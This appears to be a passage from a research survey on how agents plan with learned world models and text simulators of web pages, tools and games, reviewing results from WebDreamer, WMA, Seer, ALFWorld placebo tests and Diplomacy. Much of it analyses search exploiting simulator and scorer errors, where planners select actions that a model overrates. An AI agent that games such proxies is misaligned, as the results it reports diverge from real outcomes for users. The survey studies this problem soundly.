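A simulator that misleads its own planner may still be useful for comparing plans from another source. Liu and colleagues tested this on the AntMaze simulator whose gradient planner had stopped making real progress after 10 steps. At 300 saved states, they took eight plans from each of three sources, used the simulator to select the best, and executed every plan.

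| Source of the eight plans | Simulator picks the truly best plan | True error of its pick | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Network that proposes actions for the goal | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Chance is 12.5%, so the simulator could not rank the results of its own search. This may be partly because eight optimised plans all have low predicted costs, which leaves little difference to rank them by, but that doesn't explain why the overestimation was about nine times as large as for recorded actions. Gradient search still gave better picks than the recordings, because the recorded actions were not aimed at the current goal. The proposal network's plans were relevant and had small errors. On a larger set of states, the average true error was 20.2 when the simulator chose among 100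 of the network's proposals, compared with 22.8 at best for gradient search.

Liu and colleagues explain why judging plans is easier than improving them. Improving a plan by gradient search depends on how steeply the model's error changes between neighbouring plans, and the error can change steeply even where it is small. Choosing among a fixed set of plans depends only on how their errors differ.

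Gradient search is therefore a plausible worst case, but the decline on Wall shows that CEM is not safe in general either. Earlier work treated CEM as safer, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that the gap between simulator and environment grew during gradient planning but not during CEM.

Two other results show little sign of exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that use gradients with planners that only sample. All overestimated returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step planning horizon and 2.41 to 2.56 with a 30-step horizon. According to the paper, some overestimation is expected because its value function is trained to estimate high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small gaps between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent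 swings up a two-link pendulum. It suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning after every step kept the gaps small, but it checked only this task.

### Model error or search error

Yin and colleagues offer a way to measure search error, which they define as any failure that another planner with the same simulator, cost function and budget would avoid. They count all other failures as model error. Nobody can test every such planner, but any that fails less often than the released one gives bounds on both errors. If the released planner fails at rate F₀ and the better one at rate F₁, search error is at least F₀ − F₁ and model error is at most F₁.

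Yin and colleagues' better planner is a small change to CEM. The simulators take actions in blocks of five, and the released CEM draws all five independently, so they partly cancel and the agent rarely tries a large move in one direction. Their planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors (38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty).

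This share includes both good plans that the planner missed and bad plans that the simulator overrates. To tell them apart, Yin and colleagues recorded predicted and reached costs on 24 PushT tasks. With repeated actions, CEM's median predicted cost (0.075) was close to its median reached cost (0.081). They then tested repeated actions with a planner that executes the single plan with the lowest predicted cost, whereas CEM executes the mean of its best plans. This planner's median predicted cost was 0.132, but its median reached cost was 0.535. About 35% of its five-step movements were outside the training range, compared with 0.7% for CEM, and it solved 6 tasks, while CEM solved 21.

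The 55% is probably mostly plans that the search missed, because the released CEM stayed within the training range on these 24 tasks, and the official search on Wall stops after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. If so, those planners needed a better search, whereas the 30-round planner on Wall should have run for fewer rounds.

On Wall, stopping the planner earlier avoids many of the failures left after 30 rounds, and correcting the training data avoids most of them with no change to the search. The two sets can overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100%.

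### How text simulators differ

These planners choose continuous actions, so a search can make a movement slightly larger, see the predicted cost fall, and continue in the same direction. An agent choosing among clicks can't make such gradual adjustments. One CEM search also simulates 9,000 plans, while the disk-buying agent compared three suggestions from its policy. Because its options come only from that policy, the agent's search is closer to ranking recorded or proposed actions than to gradient search. Exploitation of a text simulator should therefore be slower than the decline on Wall, at least with few candidates.

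Other differences could make the problem worse for language-model agents. CEM averages its 30 best plans, which kept the PushT plans within the training range. An agent can't average 30 clicks or search queries, so it must execute a single top-scoring candidate, as the planner with the large gap on PushT did. The training range also has no simple equivalent for a sentence typed into a search box.

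The round-trip check may not carry over either. A text version would prompt a model to name the action that leads from the current page to the predicted one, and penalise a wrong answer. This could catch a predicted page that doesn't follow from the click, but it would miss the $19 disk, because the predicted page is the right one for that click and only the price is wrong.

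## How do agents plan with simulated web pages and tools?

In most published tests, planning with a text simulator raises an agent's success rate, although some strong agents do better without it. The agents usually compare only a few candidates at each step, so the tests are better evidence of whether simulation helps than of whether search exploits the simulator's errors.

### One model in two roles

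Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a planner called RAP from a single language model, LLaMA-33B. One prompt makes the model propose actions, and another makes it predict the next state. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, the state describes where each block is, and an action moves one block.

RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted states by repeating four steps.

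1. Follow the most promising action at each level until the tree ends.
2. Propose several actions there and predict the state after each.
3. Continue from one of these states, always taking the action with the best immediate reward, until the puzzle ends.
4. Use the rewards along the path to update Q, the estimated value of each action on it.

The most promising action a in a state s is the one that maximises

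Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s′)).

N(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, N(s′) is the number of visits to the state that a leads to, and w is the weight on exploration. An action's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search eventually tries the alternatives. In one puzzle, stacking the orange block on the red one achieves one goal but blocks another. RAP's first iterations made this mistake, and later ones found a plan that met both goals.

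LLaMA-33B without search solved 17% of two-step Blocksworld puzzles, 2% of four-step puzzles and no six-step puzzles. RAP solved 100%, 86% and 26% with 10 search iterations, and 100%, 88% and 42% with 20. The longer search solved more four- and six-step puzzles, so the shorter one was missing good plans. Search also has few simulator or reward errors to exploit in Blocksworld, because RAP considers only legal moves and gives by far the largest reward to predicted states that meet every goal condition. The main error it can make is mispredicting the position of the blocks.

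The advantage was smaller on school math problems, where the "state" consists of the model's own answers to sub-questions. RAP solved 48.6% of them with 10 iterations, while a majority vote over 10 ordinary attempts solved 46.8%.

### The WebDreamer loop

The web has no fixed list of rules defining which actions are legal or when an agent has succeeded, so WebDreamer uses prompts to determine both. A prompted GPT-4o proposes actions, the simulator describes their outcomes in words, and the scorer gives each outcome a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent executes the action with the highest average score, then repeats the process from the real page.

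Before the simulation, the full loop uses another prompt to filter out actions that are very unlikely to help, always keeping at least one. The agent stops when the policy chooses to stop, when it reaches a step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

Gu and colleagues used a horizon of one step in their main experiments. A single click rarely completes a task, so most comparisons probably depend on how often the scorer rates an action as on the right track.

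WebDreamer was tested on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of websites that researchers host themselves, and on two benchmarks of live websites. The results are success rates, in percent, for 2024-generation models.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
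| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Tree search on the real site | 26.2 | – | – |

With GPT-4o as the simulator, the gains on the three benchmarks are between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors if one treats the runs as independent samples. No single gain is conclusive, but all three together are unlikely to be due to chance. With the small Qwen2-VL-7B as the simulator, planning brought no gain on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained that model on 3.1 million page changes, collected by a program that clicked through websites at random, to produce Dreamer-7B, which came close to GPT-4o.

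### Does the simulation itself help?

Most of WebDreamer's gain on the shopping tasks of VisualWebArena seems to come from simulating actions, not just from having a scorer compare them. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing the simulator and having the scorer rate each proposed action directly. Success was 21.1% without planning, 22.8% with this reranking and 29.8% with the full system. Removing only the filter from the full system lowered success to 27.2%.

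These percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, which would mean that simulation solved eight more tasks than reranking. But the paper's breakdown by website gives the full system 26.3% on shopping, which would be four tasks fewer than in this comparison. If both figures describe the same setup, variation between runs could account for half of the advantage. The comparison also can't show that the agent benefits from the content of the predictions, because simulation gives the scorer more text to reason about. A placebo test, using simulations with no useful information, can separate the effect of the content from that of the extra text.

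### The effect of a longer horizon

Looking further ahead made WebDreamer worse. It succeeded on 37% of the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks with a horizon of one step, and on 32% with a horizon of two or three steps.

Gu and colleagues trace the decline to the actions the model imagines inside the simulation. To look two steps ahead, the model must choose a second action on a page that exists only as a short description. It tends to pick one that would advance the task, even if the predicted page doesn't offer it. For example, if the simulator predicts that "Office Products" leads to electronics, school supplies and furniture, the model may imagine clicking a link to 512 GB disks that isn't on that page. Because any first click can be followed by a promising imagined one, good and bad first clicks become harder to tell apart.

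A five-point decline on 100 tasks is a difference of five tasks, which could be chance. If the decline is real, it shows that errors accumulate over the simulated steps, but it doesn't prove exploitation. Gu and colleagues attribute it mainly to a loss of information, in which the differences between candidates become too small for the scorer to detect. The paper reports only success rates, not the predicted and true values that could reveal exploitation. A longer horizon also changes the predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

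One-step choices were also far from perfect. Gu and colleagues scored the correct action and at least one wrong action on each of 141 pages from 44 tasks. With GPT-4o as simulator, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one on 81% of the pages, but only 52% of the tasks had this result on every page. They counted ties as correct, so an agent that has to break ties would probably do worse.

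### Predicting only what changes

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, began by testing how well language models predict the result of an action on a web page. They used 100 tasks from WebArena, another benchmark of self-hosted websites. Each model received a page and the correct action, and had to choose between the actual next page and a similar page from the same session. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

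In a second test, the models had to pick the correct action out of ten. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the true result of each action. A perfect one-step simulator would therefore have raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 percentage points, but the model would still have chosen wrongly 27% of the time.

The test behind the first result is stricter than planning because the wrong page closely resembles the right one. A planner has to tell apart the results of different clicks, which may look nothing alike. This could explain why WebDreamer succeeded with a prompted GPT-4o simulator despite that result.

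Chae and colleagues then built the WMA agent, whose simulator predicts only what changes on the page. A WebArena page takes about 4,000 tokens on average, and a click usually leaves most of them unchanged. To make the training data, a program matches the page's elements before and after an action and lists those added, deleted or updated. A language model then rewrites the list as a short description. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 14,000 of these examples to act as the simulator, and a second Llama model as a value function that estimates progress towards the goal.

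They compared four versions on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions.

| Simulator | Success |
|---|---|
| None (actions scored directly) | 18.0% |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 17.5% |
| Llama trained to predict full pages | 14.5% |
| Llama trained to predict changes | 22.0% |

The agent did worse with the simulator that wrote out full pages than with no simulator, and the prompted simulator didn't help either. In their survey, Li and colleagues find that predicting the full state works well in small text environments, where one model reached about 99% accuracy per step, but that predicting changes works better for web pages. They add that descriptions of changes degrade faster than other formats as the agent plans further ahead.

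On all 812 WebArena tasks, WMA raised GPT-4o's success from 12.8% to 16.6%. With GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 9.4% to 13.5% overall. It nearly doubled on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but rose only from 18.8% to 19.3% on shopping tasks. Chae and colleagues suspect that product listings vary too much between searches for the simulator to learn them, which would make shopping for a cheap disk one of the harder cases.

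They also sorted 50 wrong predictions by type. In 42% of them, the simulator had invented content, such as products that the shop doesn't sell. Another 24% were correct but too general to be useful. Vague predictions mostly make candidates harder to distinguish, but an invented product can make a useless click look like the best one, so a search could select for this kind of error. The count doesn't show whether invented content was more common for the actions that the agent chose. Success tended to rise as the agent sampled more actions, so any harm from such selection did not outweigh the benefit of extra candidates in the range they tested.

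### Simulated tool calls

Agents also call software tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and outside services. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) had agents plan a whole sequence of tool calls using simulated responses and then execute it without revision. They compared these agents with one that reads real responses as it goes. A language model judged the results on 24 tasks, each needing two or three tool servers.

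With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, the best setup raised the overall score from 36.1 to 44.8. It used Monte Carlo tree search, with the same model simulating the tools. Most of the increase came from the score for choosing tools and parameters, which rose from 36.4 to 60.3. Task completion barely changed, from 41.7 to 41.9.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the agent without simulation scored higher on task completion (66.7) than the best agent with simulation (50.4). The two agents may not have attempted the same tasks. Dividing the paper's total token counts by its averages per task gives 23 tasks for the agent without simulation and 11 for the agent with it.

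Ganapavarapu and Patel stress that Claude made about 30 tool calls per task without simulation and between 1 and 8 with it. They propose an extra measure that rewards successful calls and low call counts. When they include it, most of the agents with simulation score higher than those without. Making fewer calls is useful when calls cost money or have lasting effects. But an agent that made 1.1 calls per task and scored only 39.9 for completion also received full marks on this measure.

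A plausible reason for Claude's loss is that the planned agents had to commit to their plans before seeing any real responses. WebDreamer observes the real page after every click, so it doesn't lose this information. The result is therefore stronger evidence against long plans without replanning than against simulation itself.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, combine simulated tool calls with replanning. Their system, Seer, guides small research agents that search the web and read pages. At each step, it runs a tree search over simulated tool responses, executes one action, and starts a new tree from the real response. The simulator learned from recorded pairs of calls and responses. The value function learned from recorded research sessions in which the target is 0 if the final answer was wrong, and otherwise

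γ^(steps remaining),

where γ lies between 0 and 1, so the target rises as a successful session nears its end. Seer executes the action that the search visited most often. The visits depend on averages over several simulated outcomes, so one inflated score should matter less than it would if the agent simply took the maximum.

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools, Seer raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B from 13.6% to 41.7% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 22.3% to 50.5%. A baseline modelled on RAP brought no gain. Averaged over several benchmarks, the 4B model scored 8.3% alone, 8.0% with the RAP baseline and 18.8% with Seer. Both methods use tree search, so the improvement more likely comes from the trained simulator and value function. Zhou and colleagues also report that prediction and scoring errors limit the benefit of a wider simulated search. This is consistent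 with search exploiting these errors, but an inaccurate scorer would limit the benefit even without exploitation.

### Revising actions before executing them

WebDreamer has to execute one of its candidate actions even if all of them are bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) present WAC, an agent that can reject all its candidates. A simulator predicts the result of each action one step ahead, and a judge scores it as 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a reason. If no score reaches a threshold, the policy proposes new actions with the judge's objections in its prompt. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the best action found. The simulator can also advise the policy before it proposes anything.

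Shen and colleagues reran WebDreamer with newer models than GPT-4o. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and tasks | No planning | WebDreamer | WAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, VisualWebArena | 22.7 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | 12.7 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| GLM-4.5v, VisualWebArena classifieds | 21.4 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.6v, VisualWebArena Reddit | 7.9 | 12.7 | 14.3 |

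WebDreamer didn't improve the score on VisualWebArena with Qwen3-VL-Plus, but it raised the score on the classifieds tasks by 12.5 points with GLM-4.5v. Its benefit evidently depends on the model and the website. WAC did better than WebDreamer in every comparison, though its 1.8-point lead on the full VisualWebArena set amounts to only about four tasks.

With Qwen3-VL-Plus, a version of WAC that started from a single proposal matched the full version's 35.7% success rate on the 56 classifieds tasks, so revision may replace some of the sampling. Chae and colleagues found less benefit from a simpler form of revision, in which the policy reconsidered its action after seeing the simulated result. This raised the success rate on map tasks from 11.6% to 13.4%, compared with 22.3% when the agent chose among several simulated actions.

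The agent revises its proposed action in response to the judge's objections until the score is high enough, so revision is also a search for actions that the judge scores highly. The final score may be high because the action has improved, or because the agent has found an action that the judge overrates or whose result the simulator mispredicts. The success rates that Shen and colleagues report don't separate these two cases.

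Comparing simulated outcomes before acting has also helped agents shop online. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tested this on WebShop, a benchmark that imitates an online shop. Looking ahead at five candidate actions raised the success rate from 14.5% to 25.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.0% to 26.5% for GPT-4o. The simulator was designed to preserve the consequences that matter for the agent's next action. A simulator without that emphasis reached 24.0% and 26.0%, so most of the gain came from lookahead itself.

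### Agents that decide when to simulate

All these systems simulate according to a fixed procedure. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* reports tests of nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that could decide for themselves whether to simulate an action. In the game, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. Most models still did worse on average with access to it, and only the GPT-5 family was an exception. Neither inaccuracy nor exploitation of the simulator can explain the losses in these tasks. Some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents often misread the predictions or failed to act on them. A fixed procedure like WebDreamer's removes the decision about when to simulate, but the scorer still has to interpret the prediction correctly.

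GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the strongest planners in these experiments, though newer models have since overtaken them. Their results differ, but they were also tested under different conditions. GPT-5 could consult an exact simulator at any time, while Claude had to write a complete plan from imperfect simulations.

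## Do wrong simulations lead agents to worse choices?

Wrong simulations can lead an agent to worse choices, but the harm varies widely. When one model both simulates and scores, its simulations often repeat mistakes already in its scores, so they change few decisions. A simulator that adds new errors can do more harm, especially if the agent can't recover from a bad action.

### A placebo test

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran the placebo test that WebDreamer's own evaluation lacked. They kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changed only the note that its scorer reads about each candidate action. In the standard version, the note is the scoring model's own prediction of the action's result.

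The tests use ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions from 267 games, each with four candidate actions. One came from a planning program that knows where every object is. Two others were possible but usually worse, and the fourth was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. For a candidate a in state s, the program calculates

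Q*(s, a) = 1 + the length of the shortest plan from the state that a leads to.

A choice is correct if no other candidate has a lower Q*. Random guessing is correct about 26% of the time.

Chen and Chen tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each model rated its candidates from 1 to 9, and Chen and Chen averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with each kind of note.

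| Note about each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The action's purpose, with no prediction | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own simulations, shuffled among candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True outcome, with success and failure flipped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
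| True outcomes, shuffled among candidates | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True outcome, with newly seen objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The scorers used the notes, since their accuracy rose by 8.1 to 11.0 points when the notes gave true outcomes and fell by 7.5 to 11.5 points when those outcomes were flipped or shuffled. The models' own simulations changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.1 points, about as little as generic text did.

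The gain from true outcomes overstates what a better simulator could achieve, because a true outcome also reveals what is inside a cupboard the agent has never opened, which no simulator can determine in advance. Hiding newly seen objects left a gain of 7.2 points for Llama-8B but only about 2.5 for the larger models. Most of the larger models' benefit came from the 572 decisions in which the best action was to look somewhere new.

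### An imagined arrival

In one of these decisions, Llama-8B's task is to examine a CD under a desk lamp. The agent is standing at a bin and has just seen the CD in it, so the best action is to take the CD. Without notes, the model gives this action its highest score, 7.34. It gives 6.82 to "go to the bin", a useless move because the agent is already there.

The model's simulation of the useless move describes the agent arriving at the bin and seeing the CD. With this description as a note, the move's score rises to 7.47 and overtakes the best action's score. The game would actually respond "Nothing happens", and with that response in the note instead, the score drops to 5.04. The move scored 6.82 before the simulation, already 1.78 points too high by that comparison, and the simulation added another 0.65. The same model produced both the score and the simulation, and both contain the same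 mistake.

Llama-8B's simulations describe 86% of the impossible actions as successful, including every move to the place where the agent already stands. The figure is 25% for Qwen-27B and 27% for Gemma-31B. All three models are poor at predicting which objects will come into view.

The simulations barely changed how often the agents chose an impossible action. Llama-8B did so in 20.7% of decisions without notes and 20.8% with its own simulations. The shares rose from 3.7% to 3.9% for Qwen-27B and from 2.6% to 2.8% for Gemma-31B. If choosing the highest-scoring action had strongly favoured actions that the simulations wrongly showed succeeding, these shares would have risen more. The test is mild, though, because each decision had only four candidates and one impossible action.

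Chen and Chen argue that a model's simulations add little information to its scores. Llama-8B's scores separate possible from impossible actions no better than chance, and its simulations do hardly better. The larger models' simulations identify the impossible action in more than 80% of decisions when the scorer already ranks that action last, but in only 62% when it doesn't.

On average, the simulations had almost no effect on agents' choices compared with having no notes, but agents chose worse with them than with corrected simulations. When Chen and Chen corrected only the predictions about whether each action would work, accuracy rose by about 6 points for Llama-8B and 2 points for the larger models.

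The effect also depends on which model writes the simulations. Simulations written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, while those written by Llama-8B lowered Qwen-27B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma-31B's by 2.5. A separate simulator can supply knowledge that the scorer lacks or introduce errors that the scorer would not have made.

### Why wrong simulations helped over whole games

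Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps. At each step, the agent sampled eight actions and kept the four most common distinct ones as candidates. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Note about each candidate | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring (the agent takes its most likely action) | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| None | 81.3 | 70.9 |
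| The action's purpose | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observation | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Own simulations, shuffled | 76.1 | – |
| Own simulation | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True outcome | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Simulations that hadn't helped with single decisions now raised Qwen-27B's success rate by 9.0 points, slightly more than true outcomes did. The recalled observation repeats what the agent last saw at the place an action leads to, or indicates that the agent hasn't been there. It contains no prediction, yet it alone recovered 6.0 of the 9.0 points.

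Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation helps by putting information the model already has next to the action it concerns. Without a simulation, the scorer gets only an action such as "go to shelf 3" and has to determine from a long history whether the agent has already searched that shelf. When Qwen-27B used its own simulations, it returned to visited places less often (32% of moves between places, down from 39%) and needed 13.7 steps per game instead of 17.3.

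In one game, Qwen-27B had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it searched twelve shelves, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and failed. With simulations, it imagined a watch on an armchair and another on a dresser. The armchair had no watch, and the agent never went to the dresser, which did have one. But it kept to plausible places, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

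This explanation fits Qwen-27B better than Gemma-31B. Recalled observations recovered only 1.5 of Gemma-31B's 6.0 points, which could be due to chance. Gemma-31B also did no better with simulation and scoring than when it took its most likely action.

The most useful notes also led to similar results. Qwen-27B solved 121 games with its own simulations, 119 with true outcomes and 117 with recalled observations. With only one run of each, these results can't show that imagined outcomes are as good as true ones, or that simulation is better than recall.

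Qwen-27B's simulations contained some useful predictions. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits to a place without notes. Chen and Chen attribute the difference to the model's beliefs about where objects tend to be. But a belief that doubles the chance of finding the object is also a useful prediction, so their results don't rule out a role for prediction.

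The same figure means that about two thirds of these visits were based on an overestimate. They did little damage because mistakes in ALFWorld waste few steps. In the 1,590 decisions, a possible but inferior action added an average of 1.51 steps, and an impossible one added a single step. The agent then saw the real room and could choose again, which may not be possible for an agent that has ordered the wrong disk.

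### Tests in which simulations did harm

Simulations lowered success in another study that used ALFWorld. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that draft an action, read a prediction of its result and then decide what to do. The study compared its own system with two existing simulators, one that retrieves similar recorded steps and one that adjusts how far ahead it predicts.

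Both simulators were tested with two language models and two agent designs, on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer tasks than it did without a simulator. The largest loss was on ALFWorld, where the share of tasks that one GPT-5.4-mini agent solved in at least one of five attempts fell from 50.0% to 30.6%. In a separate test, perfect predictions brought the agent's actions closer to those of a reference agent, while noisy predictions moved them further away.

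These agents checked one drafted action at a time, so the losses didn't come from selecting the highest of many scores. Ordinary model error, or poor use of the predictions, is enough to explain them. The results may differ from Chen and Chen's because their planner attaches a note to every candidate, which lets the scorer compare candidates. The simulators and language models also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

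Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, found an even larger loss with a planner that looked several steps ahead. Their test environment imitates a software project in which the agent can ship features, fix bugs or tidy up the code. Tidying reduces technical debt, which otherwise causes more bugs later. After 12 steps, the score is

features shipped − bugs − 0.5 × technical debt.

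A language model turned the written rules of this environment into a program, which the researchers accepted only after automatic checks. The planner tried every action sequence in the program and executed the first action of the best one. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B acted as the simulator and predicted each next state directly from the same rules.

| How the agent chose its actions | Steps simulated | Score |
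|---|---|---|
| Planning with the verified program | 3 | 7.5 |
| Planning with the true environment | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule without a simulator | – | 5.0 |
| Random actions | – | 3.8 |
| Planning with the language-model simulator | 2 | 0.0 |

The language-model simulator was slow, so its planner looked only two steps ahead. The paper gives no score for the verified program at that depth, and a shorter planning horizon can favour shipping now over avoiding technical debt that causes bugs later. Some of the simulator's replies may also have been unreadable. The planner treated these as "no change", so if there were many, it was often choosing between actions that looked identical. The score of 0.0 therefore doesn't isolate the harm from false predictions.

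False predictions probably still contributed. In eight longer trials in the same environment, the simulator made its first mistake at step 1.4 on average, so even a two-step plan would often contain an error. The experiment is good evidence that an accurate program is better than a poor language-model simulator when somebody can write down the complete rules, which nobody can do for a live website. It is weaker evidence about stronger simulators, because the model is small and dates from 2024.

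### When the simulator is right

Most agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* did worse when given an exact simulator, and failure to use it can't be the only reason. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator at least once in 99.6% of cases, yet its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 did better with the simulator in two puzzle games, rising from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

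When the researchers told agents to simulate every action before executing it, average performance fell on all four groups of tasks. Agents that called the simulator more often also tended to succeed less often, although difficult tasks may have led to more calls. In many of the failures, the agent kept simulating and replanning without making progress.

The test procedure may have added to the losses. According to the paper, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited steps, so the more an agent simulates, the fewer real actions it can take. Chen and Chen's planner simulates every candidate automatically without using any steps, and it made better choices when given true outcomes. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that an exact simulator is more useful when a fixed procedure decides what to simulate and compare.

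### Which errors affect the choice

A simulator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well an agent will plan with it. Schwoebel and colleagues also trained several small simulators on 10,000 recorded steps. A neural network predicted 70% of test steps exactly, and planning with it scored −2.6. A Koopman model, which treats the dynamics as linear after transforming the state, predicted 75% exactly, and planning with it scored 5.6. The difference in accuracy seems too small to explain the difference in planning scores.

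Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated one explanation by controlling where a simulator makes its errors. In their grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key. The other six describe distractions, such as a moving object that never affects the agent.

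The researchers measure decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE. For predicted values ŝⱼ and true values sⱼ, it is the average over 10 simulated steps of

Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝⱼ − sⱼ)².

The weight wⱼ reflects how much the best achievable result would change if only the j-th number changed. The weights add up to 1, and distractions get a weight of zero. If all twelve numbers have equal weights, the formula gives the total error instead.

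Wang and colleagues added random noise to a perfect simulator. When the noise affected only the distractions, the total error was 0.151, and the planner still reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as with the perfect simulator. When most of the noise affected the six relevant numbers, the total error was almost the same, at 0.152, but success fell to 37%.

Across 48 noisy simulators, success had a rank correlation of −0.98 with DRPE and −0.32 with total error, where −1 means that success always falls as error rises. The difference is partly by construction, because the planner never reads the distractions. A language model, however, reads the whole predicted page, so an error in an irrelevant banner could still affect the score it gives.

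Small errors in relevant numbers were harmless too. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest square, so success stayed at 97% until the noise was large enough to move predictions into the wrong square. Similarly, an error of a few cents in a disk's price won't change the agent's choice unless another disk costs nearly the same.

Chen and Chen's results suggest that the distinction also applies to text. Their agents chose correctly more often when the simulations were right about which actions would work. Being right about which objects would appear made a small difference for Llama-8B and no clear difference for the other two models.

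Zhang and colleagues found a similar result. Clearing their simulator's memory of earlier tasks cut the share of exactly correct predictions on ScienceWorld from 52% to 21%, but lowered the success rate by only 1.1 points. They point out that a wrong prediction affects success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct afterwards. In the planning test, however, the simulator kept its memory across five attempts at each task, so its accuracy probably fell by less.

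Wang and colleagues trained seven simulators from data, and neither DRPE nor total error ranked them reliably. Agents using the simulator with the lowest DRPE succeeded in only 4% of episodes, because its predictions drifted away from the training data during planning.

Another simulator had small errors on average, but its training data rarely showed an agent picking up the key, so it failed to predict that the agent would then be carrying it. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. This simulator undervalued good plans rather than overvaluing a bad one. A shop simulator that correctly predicts every page except the one after "Add to basket" could fail in the same way.

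Planning further ahead made relevant errors more harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from step to step. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, which identify the next state of a computer task well but quickly become less reliable over a full procedure. In the grid world, however, planning four steps ahead instead of one also raised the number of action sequences from 4 to 256. Each sequence had its own random errors, so the highest score was probably more inflated too. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

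### More search with the same text simulator

In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the test for exploitation on a text simulator of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. All the orders then take effect at once. A program that implements the rules can determine the true result of any set of orders, including orders that nobody gave in the original game.

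When the language-model simulator saw only the agent's own orders, comparing more candidates per move increased the predicted gain but not the real one, which is the pattern expected from exploitation. The real gain did not collapse, so the result resembles the Gaussian example with a very poor scorer more than it resembles the cross-entropy planner on Wall, whose success fell.

Ni and colleagues also gave the simulator the orders of all seven players. The real gain then rose as the agent compared more candidates, so a larger search could find better moves when the simulator had enough information. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the entire next board correctly in 65.1% of cases with everyone's orders and in 20.8% with only the agent's. In the phases when units move and fight, its accuracy was 30.8% with everyone's orders and 1.8% with only the agent's. Assuming that the agent's orders succeed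 and everyone else does nothing was right 1.9% of the time.

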